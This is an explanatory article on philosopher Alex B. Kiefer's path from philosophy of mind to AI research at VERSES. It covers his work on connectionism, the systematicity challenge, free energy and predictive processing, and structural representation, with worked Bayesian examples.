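# Alex B. Kiefer: from philosophy of mind to AI research at VERSES

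## Who is Alex Kiefer, and what path did the career take?

Alex B. Kiefer is a philosopher of mind who moved into artificial intelligence research. Most of Kiefer's published work concerns the idea that a brain or a machine can come to represent the world by learning a statistical model of where its sensory data come from. Kiefer earned a doctorate in philosophy at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY) in 2019 and had joined Monash University in Melbourne by 2020. By late 2022, Kiefer also belonged to the Los Angeles research lab of the company VERSES. The lab's best-known member was Karl Friston, the neuroscientist at University College London whose theory of the brain supplies much of the mathematics in Kiefer's later papers.

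### From art school to a philosophy doctorate

Kiefer's first degree was a Bachelor of Fine Arts, with honors, from the Tyler School of Art at Temple University in May 2004, according to a CV dated March 2019 (Kiefer, 2019). In 2005 the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism* published Kiefer's eleven-page article "The Intentional Model in Interpretation". Its title points to an old dispute in aesthetics about whether the intentions of an artist or author settle what a work means. The next publication on the CV, from 2017, is not about art. However, Kiefer gave a commentary at a meeting of the American Society for Aesthetics in 2007, and Kiefer's profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, still lists aesthetics as an interest.

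Kiefer was at the CUNY Graduate Center by 2005 and held a teaching fellowship from that year until 2010. Kiefer's advisor there, David Rosenthal, is best known for the higher-order theory of consciousness, according to which a mental state is conscious when the person also has a thought about being in that state. Kiefer gave a talk in 2007 on a rival theory's challenge to this view, and talks on related problems in 2008, 2010 and 2012. A 2014 talk, "Efficient Coding and Higher-Order Representation", connected the topic to a notion from information theory, and in 2016 Kiefer presented a poster at a Dartmouth workshop on predictive coding, a theory of how the brain handles sensory signals. The short biography *Alexander B. Kiefer*, on the website of Philosophy and Predictive Processing, was written while Kiefer was still a doctoral candidate and lists unsupervised learning in neural networks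 first among Kiefer's research interests. Kiefer therefore turned towards machine learning during the doctorate, years before any job in AI.

Kiefer taught throughout, first as a graduate teaching fellow for two years, then as an adjunct lecturer at Brooklyn College from autumn 2008 to spring 2013 and at William Paterson University in New Jersey from autumn 2013. Kiefer still held the William Paterson post in March 2019. The courses included logic, philosophy of religion, moral issues in business, and a graduate course on the history and systems of psychology.

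Kiefer defended the dissertation, "A Defense of Pure Connectionism", with honors in October 2018, about thirteen years after the fellowship began. In it, Kiefer argued that networks of simple connected units, which learn from data, can explain thinking. CUNY awarded the doctorate in February 2019, by which time Kiefer had also completed an interdisciplinary concentration in cognitive science. Eric Mandelbaum chaired the committee, which also included Rosenthal, Gary Ostertag, Richard Brown and Jakob Hohwy of Monash. Kiefer and Hohwy had already published one paper on mental representation and had a second in press.

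### Monash and VERSES

Hohwy leads Monash's Cognition & Philosophy Lab, which combines experiments with theoretical work on consciousness, rationality and the self. According to the Wheeler Centre's speaker biography, *Jakob Hohwy*, Hohwy also directs the university's Centre for Consciousness and Contemplative Studies and wrote *The Predictive Mind*, a book about how the brain makes predictions.

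Kiefer joined Monash between March 2019 and May 2020. The CV of March 2019 lists no post there, and the preprint of *Psychophysical identity and free energy*, which Kiefer posted in May 2020, has Monash beside the name. The *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* received the paper on 15 May and published it on 5 August 2020, with the Monash philosophy department as Kiefer's address. These affiliations do not give a job title or a starting date, and the paper reports no funding that would tie the post to a particular grant. *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, a commentary by Kiefer and Hohwy that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published on 29 September 2022, places Kiefer in Hohwy's lab.

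By then Kiefer was also working with VERSES. The October version of *Capsule Networks as Generative Models* (Kiefer, Millidge and colleagues, 2022), a paper on image recognition first posted in September 2022, lists Kiefer at both the VERSES lab and Monash. The VERSES Research Lab's page, current as of November 2022, lists Kiefer among fifteen members. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from December 2022, again gives both affiliations, so the two posts evidently overlapped.

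Kiefer already knew some of the lab's people. In the 2020 paper, Kiefer thanked Maxwell Ramstead, later a colleague at VERSES, for comments on a draft, and Friston for correspondence. In March 2022 Kiefer published an article with Ramstead and Ryan Smith on whether Friston's theory leaves room for ordinary desires. These contacts plausibly led to the job, but this is only a guess.

One of Kiefer's later affiliations is probably a misprint. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023), by Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, lists him under two numbered affiliations, VERSES and a department of clinical neurosciences at Oxford. An Oxford post appears nowhere else. The next affiliation in the list is Hohwy's centre at Monash, and no author has its number, so the number for Oxford beside Kiefer's name is likely off by one.

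Kiefer remained connected to Monash University, which lists a 2025 preprint by Kiefer and Hohwy, "A predictive architecture for the attitudes". *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, first posted in October 2025) lists Kiefer at the Monash centre and at the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies in Santa Monica, California, and no longer at VERSES.

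### The ideas behind the work

Reading Kiefer's papers requires some knowledge of statistics and machine learning, starting with neural networks. A neural network is a computing system made of many simple units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on an output that depends on the total. Training adjusts these weights, which determine what the network can do without anyone writing rules into it.

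Engineers often train networks by giving them the right answers, such as a label for each picture. In unsupervised learning, the network gets only the data. Kiefer starts the 2020 paper from the view, common in machine learning and increasingly common in neuroscience, that animals probably do most of their learning this way.

A network trained without labels can still learn a generative model, which is a model of how hidden causes produce the data. A generative model of street photographs would include variables for the cars, the light and the position of the camera, and could produce an image from them. Perception works in the opposite direction, because the perceiver has to work out the causes from the image. Bayesian inference is the standard account of how to do that when several causes could have produced the same data.

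Suppose that someone at home hears a scratching at the window, and that either a cat or a branch is out there, but not both. Before the sound, the two are equally likely, so each has a prior probability of 0.5. A cat would make such a sound with probability 0.3 and a branch with probability 0.2; these are the likelihoods. Together the priors and likelihoods make up a very small generative model. Bayes' theorem combines them:

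p(cause | data) = p(data | cause) × p(cause) / p(data)

For the cat, the numerator is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. For the branch, it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Their sum, 0.25, is p(data), the probability of hearing the sound under this model, which statisticians call the model evidence. Dividing by it gives the posterior probabilities, 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6 for the cat and 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4 for the branch. After hearing the sound, the listener has gone from even odds to thinking the cat is somewhat more likely.

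With two causes this is easy. The trouble is the sum in p(data), which runs over every possible combination of causes. A model with a hundred causes, each either present or absent, has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and no brain or computer could add them up one by one. Variational inference gets around this by replacing the calculation with a search. The system starts with an approximate belief about the causes, usually written q, and adjusts it to lower a quantity called variational free energy:

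F = KL(q ‖ posterior) − ln p(data)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief q is from the exact Bayesian answer. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The second term, the negative logarithm of the evidence, measures how surprising the data are under the model, regardless of what the listener believes. In the example it is −ln 0.25, or about 1.386. A listener who assigns the cat a probability of 0.6 has a free energy of 1.386, the lowest possible with this model. The free energy is 1.407 for a listener at even odds and 1.613 for one who is 90 per cent confident in the cat.

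Written this way, F still seems to require the posterior and p(data), the very things that are hard to compute. But the same quantity has another form:

F = Σ q(cause) × ln [ q(cause) / p(data, cause) ]

Here p(data, cause) is just prior times likelihood, the 0.15 and 0.10 from before. For the listener at even odds, the sum is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.15) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.10), which again comes to 1.407, and the figure 0.25 never enters. In a large model the sum over all causes would still be too long, so in practice q has to take a restricted form, for example one that treats the causes as independent of each other. As Kiefer notes in the 2020 paper, this buys tractability at the cost of accuracy. (That paper uses the letter F for the negative of free energy and so speaks of maximizing it. The mathematics is the same.)

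Perception and learning both lower free energy. In perception, the model stays fixed while q moves closer to the posterior, which shrinks the first term. In learning, the model changes so that the kind of data the system keeps receiving becomes less surprising. If the listener learned from experience that cats scratch with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3, the evidence would rise from 0.25 to 0.35 and the second term would fall from 1.386 to about 1.05.

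In the white paper, Friston and colleagues divide free energy a third way, as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the distance of the new belief from the prior, and accuracy is how well the new belief accounts for the data. The trade-off between them acts as a form of Occam's razor. When the listener's belief moves from 0.5 to 0.6, complexity rises by about 0.02 and accuracy by about 0.04, so free energy falls. Going on to 0.9 would add more complexity than accuracy.

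The name "free energy" comes from physics. In thermodynamics, the Helmholtz free energy of a system is its internal energy minus its temperature times its entropy, and the variational quantity has the same form with the temperature set to one. Hermann von Helmholtz, after whom the thermodynamic quantity is named, was also an early proponent of the view that a perceiver uses an internal model to anticipate sensory input. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, a survey of this history, reports that Helmholtz never connected the two ideas and that Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues first did so, in a neural network they called the Helmholtz machine. Kiefer's 2020 paper goes further and proposes that in a brain the two free energies may be the same.

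Predictive processing applies this to the brain. On this theory, the cortex holds a layered generative model. Each layer sends predictions of activity down to the layer below and uses the errors that come back up to revise its estimates. In Friston's version, reducing these errors amounts to lowering free energy. Kiefer and Hohwy prefer the name prediction error minimization.

A system can get rid of an error by revising its model or, as *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* explains, by acting on the world so that its predictions come true. Active inference, Friston's account of behavior, takes the second method as the basis of all action, and treats perception, learning and action as ways of minimizing free energy. Preferences enter the model as prior beliefs. For example, a creature that prefers warmth expects to be warm and acts to make that expectation true.

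An agent that is planning does not yet have the data an action will bring, so it compares possible actions by their expected free energy, which Friston and colleagues divide into risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between the outcomes an action would probably bring and the outcomes the agent prefers. Ambiguity is how poorly the resulting observations would reveal their causes. Rearranged, the formula favors actions that bring preferred outcomes and actions that bring information, so it accounts for curiosity as well as the pursuit of goals. For example, the listener at the window could open the curtain to look. If one look would settle whether the visitor is a cat or a branch, the expected gain in information is about 0.67, in the same units as before, and that counts in favor of looking even if the listener does not care which it is.

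Friston's free energy principle is more general still. Under this principle, any system that persists, from a cell to an ecosystem, can be described as minimizing free energy. A system can fit this description without containing a model of anything. In the 2020 paper, Kiefer points out that in the most general form of the principle, the generative model only specifies which states to expect of the system. For the sophisticated representations found in brains, Kiefer makes the stronger assumption that the system's internal states encode the model at least implicitly.

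## What did Kiefer argue about neural networks and thought?

In the dissertation "A Defense of Pure Connectionism", Kiefer argued that neural networks can, at least in principle, model even abstract thought and language use, and that recent results in machine learning were starting to show this in practice. The word "pure" distinguishes the view from hybrid theories, which combine statistical learning with a separate system of symbols. The main obstacle to the view was an argument that connectionists had been trying to answer since 1988.

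### The systematicity challenge

Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity and argued that neural networks cannot explain it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the classical theory that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols. On this theory, the thought that Mary loves John contains a symbol for each person and a symbol for loving, arranged in a certain order. A mind that has these symbols and a rule for arranging them can also form the thought that John loves Mary. Inference, on this theory, also consists of operations on symbols. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the example of "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". A symbolic system can replace Ann's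 name with a variable to get "Someone introduced Bill to Claire", and the same operation works on any other name.

In a network, a thought is a pattern of activity across many units. The pattern for "Mary loves John" need not have parts that stand for Mary and for John, and an engineer could wire a network that represents this sentence but not "John loves Mary." *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that Fodor and Brian McLaughlin later called connectionist theory "absolutely indifferent" between wiring a network this way and wiring it to represent both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could at best explain how the brain implements a symbolic system, much as a description of circuits explains how a computer runs a program.

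### Thoughts as vectors

Kiefer's argument starts from how neural networks represent things. The activity of a group of units is a list of numbers, called a vector, which marks a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Kiefer's core principle, which earlier philosophers of connectionism shared, is that vectors close together in this space have similar meanings. Networks that learn word vectors from text end up with this arrangement because words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. "Cat" is placed near "dog" and far from "Tuesday", so much of what the network learns about cats carries over to dogs.

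However, similarity between words does not show who loves whom. Suppose the vector for John is (1, 0) and the vector for Mary is (0, 1). The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add up the vectors for its words. "Loves" contributes the same amount to "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so it can be left out here. John plus Mary and Mary plus John both equal (1, 1), so the sum represents who is involved but not who loves whom.

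Kiefer compared a wide range of connectionist replies to the challenge and found two main lines among them. One is the family of vector symbolic architectures, which bind each word to its role in the sentence before adding anything up. Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's chief opponents, proposed an early method of this kind. Let the role of agent (the one who loves) be (1, 0) and the role of patient (the one who is loved) be (0, 1). The outer product of a role and a word, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the role by every number in the word and sets out the results in a grid. With a semicolon between the rows of the grid, the two sentences become:

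John loves Mary: agent ⊗ John + patient ⊗ Mary = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

Mary loves John: agent ⊗ Mary + patient ⊗ John = [0 1; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The grids differ, so the network can tell the sentences apart. It can also recover the words. Multiplying a grid by the agent vector picks out its top row, which is (1, 0), or John, in the first sentence and (0, 1), or Mary, in the second. This recovers the words exactly because the two role vectors are at right angles to each other.

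The core principle also applies to whole sentences. If Jack resembles John and has the vector (0.9, 0.1), then "Jack loves Mary" is the matrix [0.9 0.1; 0 1]. Its distance from "John loves Mary" is about 0.14, and from "Mary loves John" about 1.9. A network that has learned how to respond to the sentence about John has therefore already learned much of how to respond to the one about Jack.

The drawback is that the grids get large. If each word and role has 300 numbers, a grid has 90,000, and putting that sentence inside another one ("Bill thinks that John loves Mary") takes 27 million. Later vector symbolic architectures compress the result back to the original length, but this adds some noise when the network retrieves a word.

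The other line of reply is compositional vector space semantics, which builds vectors for phrases out of word vectors. Its symbolic counterpart is the work of the logician Richard Montague. Repplinger, Beinborn and Zuidema (2018) explain in *Vector-space models of words and sentences* that Montague found a systematic way to translate sentences into logic. "Gottlob loves Yoshua", for example, becomes love(g)(y). The vector models also build up a sentence's meaning step by step. In one design from the early 2010s, a network takes the vectors for two neighboring words or phrases, produces a single vector of the same length, and repeats this until one vector stands for the whole sentence. Word order matters because the network treats its two inputs differently. If John were (1, 0) and Mary were (0, 1), and the network doubled the first vector and added the second, John followed by Mary would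 give (2, 1), and Mary followed by John would give (1, 2).

In a model like this, the word "bachelor" and the phrase "unmarried man" are points in the same space and can lie close together. A symbolic theory usually treats the word as a basic unit and the phrase as a structure. Kiefer argued that connectionists have to rethink this distinction between word-level and phrase-level meaning. Kiefer also argued that representation and processing are continuous across language, vision and other domains, and drew on large-scale applications such as machine translation.

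If operations on vectors can already combine words, keep track of roles and generalize to similar cases, a mind has little need for a separate symbol system. That would weaken the case for the hybrid theories Kiefer criticized, which combine symbols and statistics because symbols seem to handle structure well and statistics seem to handle uncertainty well. Kiefer also linked connectionist representation to Bayesian and free energy theories of the brain, and offered a single rebuttal of the criticisms that all three face.

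### Perception as inference

The dissertation's other revision concerns the distinction between inference and association. Critics of connectionism often say that networks only associate one thing with another, whereas a thinker draws conclusions. Kiefer had already attacked this contrast in *Literal Perceptual Inference* (2017), which discusses Helmholtz's proposal that what people see is the conclusion of an unconscious inference from the senses. Helmholtz doubted whether "conclusion" was the right word in its ordinary sense, but Kiefer argued that it was.

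Kiefer took his account of inference from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. On this account, a person starts from all of their current beliefs and revises them into a set that explains more and is more coherent, with as few changes as possible, rather than working through an argument line by line. Suppose someone believes that Ann is at home whenever her lights are on, sees the lights on, and then meets Ann at the station. These beliefs conflict, but logic doesn't determine which one to drop. Most people would give up the rule about the lights, because doubting their own eyes would force them to change far more of their beliefs. Kiefer extended the account to degrees of belief and to suppositions, and added that a change of view is rational if it tends to lead from truths to truths.

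This seems to leave no room for bad reasoning, because a process that fails the standard would not be inference. Kiefer's preferred reply is that people who reason badly are often solving the wrong problem correctly. For example, if a disease affects 1 per cent of people, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about an 8 per cent chance of having the disease. Someone who ignores how rare the disease is and answers 90 per cent has made a well-known mistake, but by Bayes' theorem that answer would be correct if half of all people had the disease. Kiefer conceded that this reply needs more defense than the paper gives it.

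Other philosophers hold that inference must be deliberate. According to Paul Boghossian, the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. John Broome requires the thinker to be disposed to find the step right by the rule they are following. Kiefer replied that people draw conclusions in spite of themselves, including ones they dislike. Kiefer also argued that someone can wake from a nap with the solution to a problem, which suggests unconscious reasoning. Broome's condition would also exclude animals that can plausibly reason but cannot monitor their own reasoning. These are good reasons to think that inference can happen without awareness, but weaker evidence that early vision is an example, since the napper had at least been trying to solve the problem.

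Eric Mandelbaum, who later chaired Kiefer's committee, raised the objection closest to the dissertation. He held that a mental step is an inference only when it happens because the thoughts have the right logical form, not because past experience linked them. Kiefer answered with the everyday induction from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet." The strength of this inference depends on how often the streets are wet when it rains. So does the strength of a learned association between rain and wet streets, and neither depends on the grammatical structure of the thoughts. Mandelbaum had also suggested that associations, unlike inferences, run equally in both directions. But in Hebbian learning, a standard model of how brain connections change, the link from one neuron to another grows stronger when the first fires just before the second, so each direction has its own strength. Kiefer's reply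 works well for induction but leaves open whether some deductions need thoughts with internal structure. He allowed that such structure may be the best explanation of certain kinds of inference.

Kiefer argued that perceptual states can be true or false, as the account requires, because even a picture-like representation can consist of many small claims, for example about how bright the light is at each point. Nico Orlandi had objected that the early stages of vision only detect nearby causes and do not represent anything. In reply, Kiefer relied on structural representation, the view that a system's states can represent the world by mirroring its structure, as a map does.

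To show how a network could carry out such inferences, Kiefer turned to a design that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1983. Each unit stands for a proposition and is either on (true) or off (false). The probability that it switches on is the probability that the network assigns to the proposition. With the scratching at the window from the earlier example, Bayes' theorem can take this form:

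p(cat | sound) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = ln(prior odds) + ln(likelihood ratio)

The prior odds are 0.5 / 0.5, whose logarithm is 0, and the likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.2, whose logarithm is about 0.405. Putting 0.405 into the formula gives 0.6, the same answer as before. The same formula gives the probability that one of Hinton and Sejnowski's units switches on. The unit's threshold supplies the prior odds, and the weight of its connection to the evidence supplies the likelihood ratio. As the units update one another, the network tends to settle into states of low energy. Energy measures how badly the propositions clash with each other and with the input. Kiefer identified this settling with Harman's search for a coherent view.

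The match is weaker for some later networks. The Helmholtz machine of 1995 recognizes its input in a single upward pass, without using its expectations, and Kiefer conceded that it arguably does not infer in Harman's sense. In Friston's model, by contrast, expectations and evidence both shape the result, and the weight given to each controls how far the system revises its estimate.

Kiefer also addressed the objection that the account covers too much. If any set of variables that affect one another can count as a set of propositions, then almost any regular process in the brain might be an inference. Kiefer replied that the account is only as permissive as the theory of representation behind it, and that structural representation may exclude simple networks in which signals run only from input to output. The paper does not fully defend that theory, so its conclusion depends on the theory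 being correct.

### How the thesis has held up

The practical side of Kiefer's thesis looks much stronger now than in 2019. Language models are neural networks that learn from text, and they write, translate and answer questions without anyone programming a grammar into them. They can tell "Mary loves John" from "John loves Mary", but it is less clear how they do it. In *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, McCoy (2025) describes an apparent paradox in that linguists have traditionally represented sentences with symbolic structures, while networks use vectors. McCoy hypothesizes that trained networks implicitly form products of roles and fillers like the grids above. If so, networks can learn what the designers of vector symbolic architectures built in.

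In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni made the most direct attempt to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, reporting in *Nature* that a network could match human systematicity. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on many artificial languages. In each language, some words stood for colored discs and others for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. One color word appeared in the examples only on its own, and the network then had to use it in combinations.

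Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the best version of this network on 100 new strings from the same kind of language. It got 51 right under every pairing of words with colors, 24 right under only some pairings, and 25 wrong under all of them. The network could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but when the first word was a different color, it gave the intended answer for only 46 per cent of the pairings. Shuffling the order of the examples raised this to 64 per cent. Accuracy was 62 per cent when the word held back was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. The network had trained on operations with outputs between two and eight discs long, and it could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once.

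These are serious failures for a network that its designers had reported as perfectly systematic. They are much weaker evidence about large language models, which train on far more varied material. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite GPT-4's score of 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task, but that model dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to current models. Nobody tested people on the new strings, though the researchers strongly suspect that people would do better.

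Even if a network scored perfectly, the strongest objection to Kiefer would remain, because Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of systematicity, and systematic behavior alone does not provide one. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: a loves a, a loves b, b loves a, and b loves b. A mind could store them as a list and use all four perfectly, but the list would not explain why every mind that has one of the sentences has the other three. On this view, a trained network might be a very long list or something like one, and its success would not rule that out.

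The classical theory has a version of the same problem. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that a machine can compute with symbols for John, Mary and loving without being systematic, for instance if one of its rules lets only John's name come first. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that such machines are possible, but reply that someone has to add the restriction on purpose, so symbolic systems are systematic by default.

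A defender of vector symbolic architectures can give the same reply. Once a network has vectors for John, Mary, agent and patient, the outer product is defined for every pairing, and blocking any pairing would require an extra rule. Indeed, Goodale and Mascarenhas limit their negative verdict to generic networks, which lack built-in constraints that guarantee the core properties of symbolic systems. The difficulty for Kiefer is that Fodor and Pylyshyn would call a network with such constraints an implementation of a symbolic system, which is the role they had always allowed connectionism.

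Kiefer's core principle suggests a way to resist this. In the example, "Jack loves Mary" lies close to "John loves Mary" because of their vectors, and a purely symbolic description leaves out that closeness. If that closeness helps explain how people generalize, the network is more than the hardware for a symbolic program. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on deep networks, leaves this possibility open by asking whether these networks have a new, non-classical form of compositionality, or whether their success shows that thought doesn't require compositionality.

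## What did Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy say about how a predictive brain represents the world?

Kiefer and Hohwy argued that a predictive brain represents the world much as a map represents a city, because the relations among the brain's internal states mirror the relations among things outside it. This idea is called structural representation. Their joint papers set out the theory behind it, and Kiefer relied on it when he defended the view that perception is literally inference.

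The collaboration began while Kiefer was a doctoral student in New York. In *Chapter 8* (2014), written for a Birmingham philosophy blog, Kiefer presented the chapter on surprise and misrepresentation from Hohwy's *The Predictive Mind*. Kiefer considered two topics crucial, misrepresentation and the choice between causal and descriptive theories of what mental states are about. *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* (Kiefer and Hohwy, 2017) discusses both. The journal *Synthese* received the paper in November 2016 and put it online in May 2017, well over a year before Kiefer defended the dissertation.

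### What makes a brain state about something

Suppose a pattern of activity in someone's brain is about dogs. On causal theories, it is about dogs because dogs regularly cause it. But on a foggy evening a sheep may cause it too. If the pattern is about whatever causes it, it is about dogs-or-sheep, and a person who takes a sheep for a dog has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Some causal theorists try to solve it by counting only the causes present during learning, or only those that mattered in evolution. On functional role theories, a state's content depends instead on what the state does inside the system, including which other states lead to it and follow from it.

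Kiefer and Hohwy started from structural resemblance, building on Gładziejewski's *Predictive coding and representationalism* (2016). Gładziejewski argued that predictive coding involves genuine representations, which are structural models that guide action and let the system detect its own errors.

Kiefer and Hohwy held that a resemblance counts as representation only if the system exploits it to do something, as a rat does when it finds its way through a maze using a map in its hippocampus. They required this because any two things resemble each other in some respect, and because resemblance runs both ways. A city resembles its map as much as the map resembles the city, but the city does not represent the map.

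The parts of a structural representation do not have to resemble what they stand for. A dot on a subway map doesn't look like a station, but it stands for one because of its place among the other dots and lines. In the same way, a brain state could stand for dogs because its links to the states for barking, fur and leashes match the links between dogs and those things in the world. One consequence is holism, meaning that what one state is about depends on what the others are about.

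These links are inductive inferences, like inferring wet streets from rain, so a state with the right role in the network also has the right place in a structure that resembles the world. Kiefer and Hohwy concluded that a part's functional role in effect determines its content. In a later chapter for a Routledge companion, they combined resemblance with truth-conditional approaches to representation, according to the abstract on PhilPeople.

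Kiefer and Hohwy give causes a smaller role. A state for dogs usually occurs when dogs are around, because the system learned from a world with dogs in it. This helps an observer work out what the state is about, but on their account it isn't what makes the state about dogs. Their main reason is that people can imagine things that don't exist. Someone can daydream about a nonexistent city and plan a route through it, so a structural representation must first of all stand for a possible world. Perception is the special case in which the senses keep that possible world close to the actual one.

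### Learning without a teacher

Kiefer and Hohwy turned to unsupervised learning partly because an account of how representations get their content cannot assume a teacher who labels things correctly. The learner would already have to understand the labels. In photographs of natural scenes, pixels that form an edge occur together far more often than randomly scattered pixels do. Edges tend to occur together as shapes, and shapes as objects. A layered network can detect the regularities at one level and use what it detects as the data for the next, until its states depend on one another in the way that things in the world do.

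The layers also help when causes interact. Suppose that a listener expects a dog to bark 10 meters away and hears a bark that seems to come from 14 meters. Bayesian updating moves the estimate by a fraction of the 4-meter error, and the fraction depends on precision, which is the inverse of variance:

fraction = precision of the evidence / (precision of the prior + precision of the evidence)

If the prior has a precision of 3 and the new sound has a precision of 1, the fraction is 1/4 and the estimate moves to 11 meters. That is sensible while the dog is in its pen. But when the owner takes the dog for a walk, the listener should trust the old location less and learn faster. To do this, the listener's model needs to include the owner, who affects the sound only by affecting the dog. Reducing prediction error over the long run therefore tends to bring a model closer to the causal structure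 of its surroundings.

Orlandi held that the priors in such a system are only biases in how it processes signals. On Orlandi's view, the statistics of natural scenes explain what a person sees. Someone sees a contour because a contour is the most likely cause of what reaches the eye. Kiefer and Hohwy agreed that a single prior is nothing like a map, but said that the whole network is like one. They also replied that Orlandi had left out the hard part, which is explaining how a brain comes to respond to what is likely. Kiefer had also answered Orlandi's objection to representations in early vision on his own.

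That reply makes a good case that the brain must store the statistics somehow. It is less decisive on whether the stored statistics count as representations, which philosophers still disagree about. *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing* (Facchin, 2021), for example, offers an account of the theory without representations.

### Being wrong by one's own lights

Any theory of representation has to allow for error. Hinton and Sejnowski, whose 1983 network Kiefer used as an example of inference, had proposed measuring a network's error by comparing the sensory input it would generate with the input the environment produces. Kiefer and Hohwy thought this measure was incomplete, because two quite different sets of hidden causes could in principle produce the same input, and they wanted one that also covered beliefs about the causes.

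Their proposal uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's current belief, q, and the exact posterior under its own generative model. Recall the listener at the window, whose model gives a cat a probability of 0.6 and a branch 0.4. If the listener is nevertheless 90 per cent confident in the cat, the divergence is:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats

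A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The listener is wrong by their own standards, because they are more confident than their existing beliefs about cats, branches and noises justify.

A system can reduce this error without computing the posterior, because lowering its free energy lowers the divergence by the same amount as long as the sound and the model stay the same. Kiefer and Hohwy could therefore say that this measure is available from the animal's own perspective. But it is only partly available, because a high free energy may mean either that the belief is poor or that the sound was surprising. The system can detect that the error is shrinking, but not how much is left.

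Being wrong about the facts is a separate matter. Suppose that in this neighborhood branches cause 80 per cent of such noises. A listener who gives the cat exactly 0.6 makes no internal error, but has a model that fits the neighborhood badly. For this case, Kiefer and Hohwy compared the posterior with c, the actual probabilities of the causes:

KL(posterior ‖ c) = 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.8) ≈ 0.659 − 0.277 = 0.382 nats

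Only an outside observer who knew c could work this out. Kiefer and Hohwy argued that the internal measure is nonetheless very likely to track the external one over time, because the world causes the sensory input that keeps correcting the model. This is plausible for an animal with long and varied experience, but they did not prove it. A system with narrow or misleading data could have beliefs that fit its model perfectly but don't match the world well.

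The external measure also works better for averages than for single events. On any one evening, the noise has one cause. If that cause is a branch, the true probability of a cat is zero, and the formula gives an infinite error to anyone who assigns a cat a probability above zero. Kiefer and Hohwy accepted that even a very good model will sometimes favor a false hypothesis, and presented both divergences as measures of average misrepresentation.

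Kiefer and Hohwy concluded from this proposal that there is no deep difference between ignorance and misrepresentation. In the case of the sheep in the fog, suppose that most dogs weigh around 20 kilograms and most sheep around 70. A system with separate hypotheses for the two can predict two clusters of weights. A system with a single "dog-or-sheep" hypothesis would fit one bell curve to all the weights, with its peak near 45 kilograms, a weight few dogs or sheep have. Both systems may do equally well in the fog, but the second will make larger errors over time. On this account, a small child with one word for both animals is slightly wrong, because the child's concepts make the world simpler than it is, though many people would say the child merely knows less than an adult.

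### One free energy or two?

In the 2020 paper *Psychophysical identity and free energy*, Kiefer proposed that the thermodynamic free energy of a living system directly encodes its variational free energy. If so, a brain improves its beliefs and runs down its usable energy in a single process, which psychologists and physicists describe differently.

The formulas for variational and thermodynamic free energy have the same form, but there are two problems with treating them as the same quantity. First, variational free energy involves both a belief and a generative model, whereas a physical system has only one probability distribution over its states. Second, in Friston's usual version of predictive coding, neural activity encodes the mean and variance of a belief, so variational free energy depends only on the brain's current state. But thermodynamic free energy depends on all the states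 the system might be in and how probable each one is.

Kiefer's solution was a stochastic population code, which uses firing probabilities as Hinton and Sejnowski's network does. A unit for "cat" that fires 60 per cent of the time encodes a probability of 0.6. The probability distribution over the possible physical states of a population of such units then matches the distribution over hypotheses.

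To bring the belief and the model together, Kiefer used the wake–sleep algorithm, a way of training networks such as the Helmholtz machine. In the wake phase, sensory input drives the units from below. In the sleep phase, the network's own generative model drives them from above. If S is the share of time in the wake phase, the overall probability that a unit is on is:

R(on) = S × Q(on) + (1 − S) × P(on)

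Here Q is the probability in the wake phase and P is the probability in the sleep phase. If S is one half, a unit that is on 90 per cent of the time in the wake phase and 60 per cent of the time in the sleep phase has an R of 0.75. Once learning has made Q and P equal, the physical and variational free energies match. Kiefer expected that until then they would only rise and fall together, which is a weaker relation than identity. He acknowledged that the two phases have no biological motivation and treated the argument as a first approximation. A predictive coding network with the same kind of code might do better.

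Another difficulty is that an organism that reduced its free energy to the minimum would be dead. Kiefer replied that a system can reduce its free energy partway. New input disturbs the system, which then returns towards the steady state that its energy supply maintains. This return follows part of the same path that leads to equilibrium. Partial reductions are also enough for many learning algorithms.

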